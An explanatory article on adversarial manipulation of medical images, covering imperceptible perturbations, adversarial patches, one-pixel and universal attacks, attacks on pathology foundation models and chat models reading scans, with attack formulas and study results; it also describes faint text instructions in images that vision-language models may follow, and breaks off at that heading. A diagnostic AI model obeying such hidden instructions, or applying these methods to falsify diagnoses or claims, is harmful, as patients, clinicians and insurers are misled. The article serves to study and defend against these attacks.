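# Adversarial manipulation of medical images to deceive diagnostic AI and clinicians

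## What is an adversarial medical image?

An adversarial medical image is an X-ray, scan, skin photograph or microscope slide that someone has altered or generated to mislead its reader. The reader may be a clinician or a diagnostic AI, which is software that takes a medical image and returns a finding, a probability of disease or a report. The alterations range from invisibly small changes in pixel values to a convincing fake tumour in a scan of a tumour-free lung.

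*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, an article by Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues in *Science* in March 2019, illustrates the invisible sort with a photograph of a benign mole. A neural network classified the original photograph as benign with more than 99% confidence. It classified an altered copy, which looks the same, as malignant with 100% confidence. The copy differs only by an added pattern that looks like random noise, multiplied by 0.04 to make it faint. A computer had refined this pattern in repeated steps to disrupt the network's classification as much as possible while changing no pixel by more than a tiny amount. According to the article, the probability of such a pattern arising by chance is near zero. A change of this kind is called an imperceptible perturbation, and the most it may change any one pixel is the perturbation limit, written ε.

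### How an image becomes a probability

To a computer a digital image is a grid of numbers. A pixel in an X-ray holds one brightness value; a pixel in a colour photograph holds three, for red, green and blue. The mammograms that Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, fed to a breast-cancer model measured up to 1,728 by 1,408 pixels, or about 2.4 million numbers each. A neural network multiplies such numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function and does the same again with the results, often over dozens of layers, until one score remains. Call it z. For a yes-or-no question a last formula squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

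p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a score of 5 gives 99.3%, and a score of −5 gives 0.7%. Developers run the network on thousands of images with known diagnoses, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores mostly agree with the diagnoses. This procedure doesn't ensure that the network relies on the features a dermatologist would point to. The formula also doesn't guarantee that seven in ten images given a p of 70% have the predicted diagnosis, so the 100% for the altered mole means only that its score was very large.

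Turning p into a decision requires a cut-off, which Zhou and colleagues set at 0.5. On unaltered high-resolution mammograms, their model then detected 44 of 74 cancers, a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases detected) of 59.5%. It also classified 45 of 364 cancer-free images as cancer, a false-alarm rate of 12.4%, so its specificity (the share of cancer-free images classified correctly) was 87.6%. With a lower cut-off, the model would have detected more cancers but raised more false alarms. Because of this trade-off, researchers often report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly picked diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly picked healthy one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The mammogram model had an AUC of 0.82.

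### Where the image goes

When a chest X-ray is taken, the machine's software saves the detector's reading as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which stores the patient's details and the machine's settings along with the pixels. The file goes to the hospital's PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores and delivers its images. A copy goes to the diagnostic AI, which returns a mark on the image, a priority flag or draft text. A radiologist opens the X-ray at a workstation, usually with the AI's result at hand, and signs a report. The diagnosis then becomes a billing code in a claim to the payer (the insurer or public programme that pays for the care), which may ask for the image as proof. Skin photographs can go straight from a phone or a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin camera) to the diagnostic AI. Pathologists' glass slides go through a slide scanner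 first.

Who sees an altered image depends on where along its route it was altered. If this happens before the file reaches the archive, everyone who later retrieves it works from the altered version. If only the copy sent to the AI is altered, the radiologist still has the original. If a clinic alters only the copy it sends to an insurer, the patient's own record stays correct. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, the technical paper behind the mole example, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) identify many potential attackers along this route and judge that verifying images at every stage would be extremely costly. They also stress that someone who legitimately supplies images can influence the model's output through the image alone, without breaking into any system.

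### What the AI does with it

How much harm a fooled AI can do depends on its role, which at one extreme is to work alone. In September 2026 Vara, a Berlin company, announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as the first clearance of its kind. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination, and the certificate covers only organised screening, not women with symptoms. The software may still report many mammograms alone, since Vara says around 97% of those in screening are normal. Constantin also notes that the company's headline study tested a different way of using the software.

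Other software only sorts the queue of images waiting for a radiologist. *FDA Issues Breakthrough Device Designation for AI CXR Triage Software* (Hall, 2026) reports on a product that flags chest X-rays suspicious for a collapsed lung or for air in the central part of the chest. The designation, from the US Food and Drug Administration, is meant to speed a device's development and review, but it is not permission to sell the device. If an adversarial image defeats such a tool, the radiologist still reads the X-ray, but later, and the delay can matter a good deal for a collapsed lung.

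Another type of diagnostic AI is the second reader, which works alongside the clinician. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes FDA-cleared software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Aidoc, another imaging company, is developing a feature that would go beyond this by drafting preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026).

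One system can serve two of these functions. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, the AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% with the usual reading by two radiologists, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. Results like these give clinicians good reason to use the software and to trust it, but trust brings automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

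The last use is by payers, whose software checks whether an image supports a claim. Finlayson (2019) conceded in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, written to accompany the *Science* article, that he could find no insurer or regulator using image-analysis software for approvals. Examples have since appeared in dental insurance. In January 2023, Anthem told insurance brokers in *We're adding augmented intelligence to improve dental claim processing* that software would match dental X-rays against the plan's benefits and guidelines, under human oversight. In March 2025, Overjet (2025), a dental AI company, announced an arrangement with MetLife to tell patients during dental visits what their plan covers, based on the treatment plan and documentation the dentist provides. Life Insurance International reports that Overjet's platform now automatically approves claims that meet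 an insurer's guidelines. Use outside dentistry is much less clear. A survey published in May 2025 by NAIC (2025), the association of US state insurance regulators, found that 84% of health insurers used AI, but that figure covers all uses of AI, not just image analysis.

### The kinds of manipulation

The altered mole image is an example of an imperceptible perturbation, which changes the AI's output without visibly changing the anatomy. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, often like a small sticker, that an attacker places in the image or in front of the camera to push the AI towards a chosen answer. Anyone who looks at the image will probably notice the patch, though they may not know what it is for.

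Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, are also vulnerable to hidden instructions. These models can recognize text in an image, so an attacker can add an instruction to report no abnormality, in lettering too faint or small for a clinician to notice. The model may then follow the instruction as though it were part of the user's request.

A content edit changes what the image shows. For example, a generative model adds or removes a tumour and leaves the rest of the patient's scan unchanged. A wholly synthetic image does not depict a real patient.

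| Who is deceived | Kind of manipulation | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | Imperceptible perturbation; adversarial patch; hidden text | The anatomy a clinician sees is unchanged, or the patch is in plain view |
| Clinician only | A content edit or wholly synthetic image that fails to fool the AI, or that no AI processes | The picture is convincing to the eye but does not move the software |
| Both | A successful content edit; a wholly synthetic image with no earlier scans or notes to check it against | The false finding is visible in the picture itself |

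The table assumes that a clinician looks at the image. Zhou and colleagues argue that an expert may easily catch an invisible perturbation, because the AI's wrong answer doesn't match what the image shows, and that radiologists can identify a wholly synthetic image from the patient's history and previous scans. They therefore regard content edits as the harder problem. This seems right when the case is clear-cut and the radiologist is attentive. But when software decides the case alone, no clinician is there to catch the error, and when the true diagnosis is a close call, a clinician may well miss it, because a wrong answer about an ambiguous mole can pass for a reasonable difference of opinion.

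It is not always clear what counts as an adversarial image. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues include rotating a photograph to a carefully chosen angle, which can be enough to change a network's output. They call this a possible ethical grey zone because a dermatologist could in theory hold the camera at any angle. In his FAQ, Finlayson also includes picking the most favourable of several genuine pictures. He relies on other researchers' principle that "what is important about an adversarial example is that an adversary supplied it". The definition used here requires the image to be altered, so it excludes both this kind of selection and sending in another patient's genuine X-ray. Swapping patients is also easier to catch in principle, because retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints and software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones.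 A perturbed image would still match the right patient.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the target AI. In a white-box attack, they know its structure and weights, so they can calculate which pixel changes will move its score. In a black-box attack, they don't have this information. They may send in images and observe the answers, or build a stand-in model, make an image that fools it, and hope the same image fools the target. Researchers use the term "transfer" for when an image made to fool one model also fools another. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues suggest that medicine may be unusually exposed to transfer because most of the successful published systems start from the same few ready-made networks.

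### Why a deliberate error is different

Diagnostic AI makes many mistakes even when no one has manipulated the image. A hospital's patients may differ from those in the training data, or the network may have learned to rely on something unrelated to the disease. In his FAQ, Finlayson answers "Nowhere close!" to the question of whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare, and he lists these failures among the problems he thinks of first.

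But in an attack, unlike an ordinary failure, someone can choose which patients' images are misread. The 98.5% specificity in the Swedish trial is an average over women whose mammograms nobody had selected or altered to mislead the software, so the error rate could be higher on images chosen or altered for that purpose. An attacker can concentrate on borderline cases, where specialists disagree and a reviewer would struggle to show that anything was wrong. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues note the irony that these are also the cases in which the software is likely to be most useful.

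An attacker also chooses the direction of the error. Accidental errors usually run both ways, with some cancers missed and some healthy people recalled, but a clinic that earns money by removing moles wants only the errors that label benign moles malignant. The attacker can also choose when the error happens, so the software can perform well throughout its validation and for years of routine use, then fail on the one scan that decides a claim or a treatment. More testing on ordinary images would not reveal the weakness, because the pattern that triggers it almost never occurs by accident.

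The FAQ suggests that anyone buying such a system ask whether the people who send in the images want the same thing as the people who run the software. Finlayson thinks that in many settings they do. A radiologist who sends a scan to her own hospital's AI has no reason to fool it, but a clinic that sends a scan to an insurer may have one.

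## How can a change too small to see reverse an AI's diagnosis?

A change too small to see can reverse an AI's diagnosis because its small effects add up across the image. A skin photograph shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, still holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Shifting one of them by 2% of its range has almost no effect on the AI's score, but shifting all of them by 2% can reverse the diagnosis if each moves in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong answer. An attacker can find those directions using the calculation that developers use to train the network.

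### From training to attack

Training relies on a formula called the loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. For a yes-or-no question, the usual loss is −ln(p) when the patient has the disease and −ln(1 − p) when the patient doesn't, where p is the network's probability of disease. If a healthy patient gets a p of 12%, the loss is 0.13; at 73% it is 1.3. For every weight in the network, the training algorithm calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The algorithm then nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

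An attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, keeping the weights fixed. The resulting list of slopes is written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where L is the loss, θ is all the network's weights, x is the image and y is its correct label. An entry of +5 means that a small increase in that pixel value would raise the loss by about five times as much. The software used to train networks can produce the whole list in one backward pass, so the calculation takes little computing power.

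Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the list into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the altered image and ε is the perturbation limit. The sign function replaces every positive slope with +1 and every negative slope with −1, so each pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. The method can ignore the size of the slopes because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the less important pixels by a smaller amount. With ε set to 0.007, the method made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, also describes a version for attackers who want a particular wrong answer. They replace y with that answer and change the pixels to lower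 the loss. When there are only two possible answers, both versions do the same thing.

### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier with a single layer, where the score z is just a weighted sum of the pixel values:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose n is 150,528, the pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and the weights average 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. The constant b does not affect the attack. A photograph of a benign mole gets a score of −2, which means a 12% probability of melanoma.

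Because the mole is benign, the loss rises as the score rises, and the slope for each pixel has the same sign as its weight. With ε at 0.02, the attack adds 0.02 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.02 wherever it is negative. Either way the score goes up, on average by 0.02 × 0.001 per pixel value. Writing m for the average size of a weight, the total is:

change in z = ε × m × n = 0.02 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 3.0

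The score rises from −2 to about 1, and the probability of melanoma from 12% to about 73%. No pixel value has changed by more than about five of the screen's 256 brightness levels.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 0.02, about half the changes raise the score, the other half lower it, and they nearly cancel. With weights of about equal size, the score typically changes by ε × m × √n, or 0.02 × 0.001 × 388 ≈ 0.008, and the probability stays at 12%. The earlier pattern is just as faint but changes the score 388 times as much. This is why ordinary camera noise doesn't have the same effect.

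Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a real one-layer classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Those images have only 784 pixels, so there were far fewer pixel changes to add up, and ε had to be 0.25. A change that large is easy to see, although people can still read the digits.

Researchers dispute how far the example applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are vulnerable because, despite their non-linear steps, they behave in a nearly linear way around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions, and within each region the output is an exactly linear function of the pixels. Under the linear account, an image and its altered copy should share a region, but the paper found that they did not,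 and that the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So the example correctly shows how many tiny changes can add up, but in a deep network the slopes themselves change between the original image and the altered one.

### Repeating the step

An attacker can deal with changing slopes by taking smaller steps and recalculating after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent, the standard test of a network's weakness:

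xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which after each step brings any pixel value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit. The final image therefore stays within the same limit as in the one-step method, but the attacker can adjust the direction of the changes after each step.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether such a search succeeds only from a lucky starting point by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several small test images. The loss levelled off quickly and ended at nearly the same value every time. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also used the method as a defence, training networks on the altered images.

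### The first medical test

The technical paper behind the mole example, first released in 2018, applied these methods to medicine. Finlayson and colleagues used public image collections to build three classifiers, one each for diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a referral, collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and melanoma in skin photographs. All three were versions of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network pretrained on everyday photographs. The attack took 20 steps with ε at 0.02. For the black-box version, the researchers trained a second ResNet-50 for each task, computed the perturbations on it, and gave the altered images to the original classifier. The table shows the share of images that each classifier still got right.

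| Images | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbation, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbation, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural-image patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

An accuracy of 0% is far worse than guessing and means that the attack made the classifiers get every image wrong. Their average confidence in those wrong answers was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images.

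The white-box result is about as strong as a result can be, but it assumes that the attacker has a copy of the network. The black-box result is less general than its name suggests, because the stand-in had the same architecture as the target. The attacker had in effect guessed the most important design decision correctly, yet the target still classified more than a third of the skin photographs correctly. The researchers ran these tests in 2018 on classifiers they had built themselves, and later experiments attacked more varied systems.

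### Attacks that need less access

Black-box attacks of this kind depend on transfer. In the worked example, a second classifier trained for the same task would probably arrive at similar weights, so a pattern that matches the first one's weights would match many of the second's too. Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer between deep networks in much the same way. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design can improve the odds by computing one perturbation against several different networks at once. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did this with ten networks and everyday photographs in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. The images then fooled two networks outside the group between 57% and 89% of the time, though the noise was strong enough to see, at 32 of 255 brightness levels. When the researchers flipped the same noise upside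 down before adding it, it changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers. Transfer requires no contact with the target, but it does require access to the image file and a good stand-in for the target, which usually means having suitable training images.

Each perturbation described so far is also computed for a single image. In the one-layer example, the best pattern is +0.02 or −0.02 according to the sign of each weight, whatever the photograph shows, so an attacker could compute it once and add it to every photograph of a benign mole. A deep network's slopes differ from image to image, so a universal perturbation, meaning one fixed pattern for many images, has to be a compromise. The attacker looks for a pattern within the limit ε that raises the average loss over a collection of images. It can't do better on any one image than the best pattern made for that image, but whoever adds it doesn't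 need access to the network or time to compute a new pattern for each patient.

*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* applies this approach to pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on up to millions of slides and reused for many tasks, such as detecting or grading cancer. If several products share one such network, a single pattern that disrupts it might affect all of them.

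An adversarial patch doesn't even need access to the file. The method that Finlayson and colleagues used looks for the patch q that solves:

maximise over q: E[ ln P(ŷ | A(q, X, l, t)) ]

A is the operation that pastes the patch into an image X at location l after a rotation and scaling t. P is the probability that the network gives to the attacker's chosen answer ŷ, and E is the average over many images, locations and rotations. Because of the averaging, the patch works on images that the attacker has never seen and in almost any position. The formula has no ε, so the pixels inside the patch can take any value. The attacker still needs the network or a stand-in to design the patch. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an eye doctor could then attach it to the camera lens without tampering with the computer system. They added their own patches digitally, so the experiment doesn't show how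 well a printed patch would work when photographed.

A patch might succeed just by covering the disease, or by showing the network part of another patient's disease. To check, the researchers made control patches from genuine images, choosing those to which the network gave the highest probability of the wrong answer. These patches reduced accuracy much less than the adversarial ones, as the table shows, and most of the classifier's yes-or-no answers stayed the same. But they ruined its ranking of healthy and diseased patients. The AUC, which measures that ranking, fell from 0.94 to 0.54 on chest X-rays and from 0.86 to 0.48 on skin photographs, which is about chance level.

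### Changing a single pixel

An attacker can also limit the number of pixels changed and leave the size of the change free. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, altered just one pixel in images of 224 by 224. A colour image of that size allows about 842 billion such changes, too many to try, so they used a search modelled on breeding. It starts with 100 random candidates, each a position and a colour, and makes new ones by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third. It keeps a new candidate if the network's answer moves further in the wrong direction, and repeats this for up to 100 rounds. The attacker needs no gradient or knowledge of the network, but must be able to submit up to about 10,000 versions of an image and read the exact scores each time, which a hospital or insurer could notice or prevent.

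Changing one pixel made a ResNet-50 classify normal images as diseased in 64% of cases in a pneumonia dataset, 62% in a set of retinal scans and 21% in a COVID-19 dataset, but it changed diseased to normal in only 0% to 4% of cases. Part of the reason may be that the pneumonia classifier already labelled 35% of the normal X-rays as pneumonia before any attack. The retinal classifier had no such bias, though, so this can't be the whole explanation. On another set of chest X-rays, where an image can have several findings, the attack succeeded 85% to 95% of the time and often changed diseased to normal. But for this set, any change in the list of findings counted as a success, and the classifier's training data included no normal X-rays.

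Tsai and colleagues also shrank the images before attacking them. Two of their X-ray collections are originally 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so someone altering the original file would have to change a block of around 21 pixels to get the same effect. A careful reader might notice a speck that size or mistake it for dust.

### Why the clinician's reading stays the same

The attacker calculates the pattern from one network's slopes. A person's visual system has different sensitivities, so the pattern is close to the coin-toss noise of the worked example, and its effects mostly cancel. Elsayed and colleagues list some of the differences. A network takes in the whole image at equal sharpness, while the eye moves around the picture and sees fine detail only near the centre of its gaze. The brain's visual areas also send a great deal of information from later stages of processing back to earlier ones,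 which the networks used in these attacks generally don't do.

Some evidence suggests that the difference extends to radiologists. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) gave ten radiologists and a set of neural networks the same 720 mammography exams, with the fine detail blurred to varying degrees. For soft tissue lesions such as masses, the blurring had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks worse. Much of the detail that the networks had been using lay outside the areas that radiologists marked as suspicious. Faint noise can corrupt this kind of detail without removing anything a radiologist needs. For microcalcifications, which are tiny calcium deposits, blurring made both radiologists and networks worse. The study included only 30 malignant soft tissue cases, and it tested blurring, not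 attacks, so the link to adversarial noise is an inference.

How visible the noise is depends on its strength and on the image. In a user study for *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered face photographs side by side. With ε at 4/255, or about 0.016, they did no better than chance at identifying the altered one. At 8/255, or 0.031, they were right 60.8% of the time. Finlayson and colleagues used 0.02, which falls between the two, so it is reasonable to call their noise imperceptible, though this is not certain. A clinician would rarely have the original for comparison, which makes the noise harder to spot. But radiologists often brighten the dark parts of an X-ray, which could make the noise easier to see.

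Much weaker noise can be enough. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) reduced a kidney cancer classifier's AUC from 0.96 to 0.43 with ε at 0.0015. They estimated that a person starts to notice the noise at 0.13 to 0.19, but this is a rough figure based on one doctor looking at three image tiles. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is less than half a brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so rounding would erase it when the file is saved. An attacker would need a file format with finer brightness steps, or a way to feed pixel values directly into the network.

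### Does the noise affect people at all?

Adversarial noise can sometimes mislead people too. Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 volunteers photographs for about 63 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog. Noise computed to make an AI mistake a cat for a dog caused more errors than the same noise flipped upside down. When neither answer was right, the noise also influenced which one they chose. But it was strong enough to see, and it generally didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

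Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and made the noise much weaker. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph, say of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, people picked the copy that the noise had pushed towards "cat" 52% of the time. A neural network that wasn't used to design the noise picked it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people held up across several experiments with almost 400 people each, but it was tiny and appeared only when they had to choose between two nearly identical pictures. When asked only what a picture showed, they made few mistakes even with noise eight times as strong.

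Psychologists disagree about what such findings mean. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess which label a machine will give to an image made to fool it, and concludes that people and machines share some visual features. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes most of this agreement to educated guesses from colour and other superficial clues, helped by a short list of possible answers. With better controls, agreement dropped to near chance. The sceptical reading seems safer for medicine, because a radiologist writes a report rather than choosing between two odd labels. However, the volunteers in these experiments looked at everyday objects and abstract patterns, so the results may not apply to judging a borderline mole.

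Changes to an image can alter what people see if they are computed with a network hardened by training on altered images, a method Mądry and colleagues proposed. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, changed animal photographs using both ordinary and hardened networks. Changes from an ordinary network barely affected what people reported seeing. At the largest strength tested, changes from a hardened network altered about 90% of their answers, and could steer them to a chosen animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. These changes were roughly four times as strong overall as noise of 0.02 on every pixel value, and they no longer looked like noise because they contained features of the other animal. *L-WISE* (2024) uses the same effect to help people learn to classify skin and tissue images, by exaggerating the features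 that distinguish each class. Fooling a hardened diagnostic AI might therefore require changes that a clinician can see and could also be misled by.

However, even hardened networks don't classify images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of such networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images designed to make a given network disagree with another, that network matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, and the networks did better on images designed to make other pairs disagree, but they still agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other.

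## Which medical AI systems have been fooled this way, and how easily?

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues reduced the accuracy of classifiers they had built themselves to 0%. Researchers have since fooled the large networks that developers of pathology software build on, as well as general-purpose chat models reading scans, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker with a full copy of a classifier can usually defeat it by changing each pixel value by at most one brightness level out of 256. Attacks on models that the attacker can't inspect are less reliable and use changes of about 8 to 20 levels, which a careful viewer may notice.

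### Pathology foundation models

A pathology foundation model doesn't make diagnoses. It converts a small tile cut from a slide into a list of numbers, called features, and developers then train a simple classifier on the features for each task, such as telling tumour from normal tissue. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked the features and left the classifier alone. They searched for one fixed pattern δ that solves:

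minimise over δ: E[ cos( f(x), f(x + δ) ) ], with every value in δ between −ε and ε

Here f(x) is the list of features for a tile x, and E is the average over many tiles. The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so the search looks for the pattern that makes the features of an altered tile as different as possible from the original ones. The formula doesn't include a diagnosis, so the pattern should worsen performance on any task that relies on the model.

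The search needed only 900 tiles and about 13 minutes on one graphics card, with ε at 20 of 255 brightness levels. It used one model, UNI2-h, and randomly left out parts of the calculation so that the pattern wouldn't depend on that model's quirks. The researchers then added the pattern to new tiles and tested them on UNI2-h and six other foundation models not used in the search. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect on any of the seven. The journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, appeared in June 2026 and added tests on convolutional networks (an older design) and vision-language models. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the targets.

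| Target | Task | Unaltered | With the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (used to make the pattern) | Nine tissue types | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | Nine tissue types | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Nine tissue types | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| CONCH, a vision-language model | Tissue types | 95.6% | 78.9% |
| KimiaNet, a convolutional network | Lung and colon tissue | 92.8% | 46.9% |
| CSCO, a convolutional network | Lung and colon tissue | 83.1% | 20.0% |
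| SlideChat (pattern made on its image encoder) | Questions about whole slides | 54.2% | 49.1% |

Random guessing among nine tissue types would be right about 11% of the time, so UNI2-h had lost nearly all its ability to tell them apart. SlideChat, which combines many tiles to answer questions about a whole slide, lost only five percentage points of accuracy, even though the researchers had computed this pattern on the same network it uses to process images. Accuracy fell more on some questions, such as whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, where it dropped from 79.3% to 60.6%. The researchers conclude that the damage accumulates from tile to tile. The small overall drop seems to fit better with much of the damage averaging out, though SlideChat started at 54% and so had less accuracy to lose.

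The pattern may well be visible, too. At 20 levels it is more than twice as strong as the noise that volunteers could pick out in photographs of faces, though below the rough visibility threshold that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues gave for tissue images. The pattern's makers call the altered tiles almost indistinguishable from the originals, but describe the visual changes on one outside collection of tumour images as "clear".

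An attacker using the pattern also can't choose which wrong answer a model gives. The pattern spreads the probability over the incorrect tissue types, in a way that varies by model. That might be enough for someone who wants to disrupt a laboratory, but not for someone who needs a particular benign lesion to be classified as malignant.

An attacker with copies of both the foundation model and the classifier can compute a separate pattern for each tile. These patterns reduced accuracy to 0% on the tiles they were computed for, but accuracy was still 95% when they were applied to other tiles. A pattern computed for one tissue type reduced accuracy to 29.8% on new tiles of that type.

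### Chat models that read scans

OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of GPT-5 and Gemini, so outsiders can't compute the gradients an attack needs. Researchers use CLIP, a freely available network trained to match pictures with captions, as a stand-in. *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack built this way, MedFocusLeak, which changes only the background of a scan.

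The attack begins with a false but plausible diagnosis, which GPT-4 writes and the program prints on a blank white picture. A segmentation program outlines the medically important part of the real scan, and the attack picks the ten largest square areas outside it. It then changes the pixels in those squares, by up to 16 levels, until four versions of CLIP produce features for them that resemble the features of the white picture with the false diagnosis. The formula for the loss, which the attack tries to make as small as possible, has a further term:

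loss = mismatch with the false diagnosis + λ · (ln A_lesion − ln A_background)

A_lesion and A_background measure the stand-in network's attention to the two regions, meaning how much weight each region has in the network's answer. λ sets how much this term counts. Lowering the loss therefore also shifts attention from the lesion to the altered squares. Without this term, the attack's score against Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 0.46 to 0.27.

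A GPT-4 judge produced these scores by comparing the target model's reports on the original and altered versions of each of 1,000 images and rating how far the diagnosis had moved, on a scale up to 1. The average was 0.79 for InternVL and 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL, two open models, and 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical one. GPT-5 scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on X-rays, skin images, mammograms and MRI scans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 0.43 and 0.49. Many small shifts could produce the same average as a few disastrous ones, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the diagnoses were wrong. Some shifts were disastrous. In one published example, a model described a brain MRI as showing a possible tumour, then described the altered version as completely normal.

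Three medical interns, supervised by a senior medical expert, rated 30 altered images of each type. Image quality averaged 3.5 out of 5, where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still interpretable, and 5 means the image is indistinguishable from the original. The reports scored 3.94 for how misleading they were, where 3 is mildly misleading and 5 is likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the attack is stealthy enough to deceive human experts. The ratings don't support this very well, because the average image was closer to "noticeable" than to "indistinguishable", and the interns knew the images had been altered. Weaker changes are harder to see but less effective. With a limit of 4 levels, the score against Gemini was 0.33.

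Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, took the opposite approach and concentrated the changes on the most important parts of the image. Their program uses GPT-4o to describe the image in one sentence, uses CLIP to find the regions the description refers to, and pushes the features there away from both the description and the original image. The limit of 8 levels is an average. Every pixel has an allowance of at least 1.6 levels, and the rest goes to the regions that CLIP marks as relevant, where changes can be well above 8.

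In a case study, the researchers altered 100 chest X-rays, 25 each of normal lungs, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity, and asked GPT-4.1 to choose among these four diagnoses. They had sent it no test images beforehand. GPT-4.1 got 61 of the 100 wrong. That figure probably overstates the attack's effect, because the researchers counted every misdiagnosis as a success and gave no error rate for the unaltered X-rays.

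That error rate could be substantial. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) asked chat models simple questions about unaltered medical images, such as how many kidneys were visible. GPT-5 answered 80% correctly when the anatomy was typical and 44% when it was rare. The four diagnoses in the X-ray study also overlap. The instructions to GPT-4.1 defined lung opacity as any abnormal opacity, which would include many cases of COVID-19 and pneumonia. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the attack changed the model's answer from lung opacity to COVID-19, and the model gave the new answer with high confidence and a list of invented findings. A clinician could easily believe that error, but it is much less serious than calling a diseased lung normal.

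Newer models may be no harder to fool. A stronger version of the attack, computed on three CLIP networks, succeeded 80% of the time against GPT-4o and 82% against GPT-5.4. However, the models in that test were describing everyday photographs, and another AI judged whether their descriptions were wrong.

### Instructions hidden in the picture

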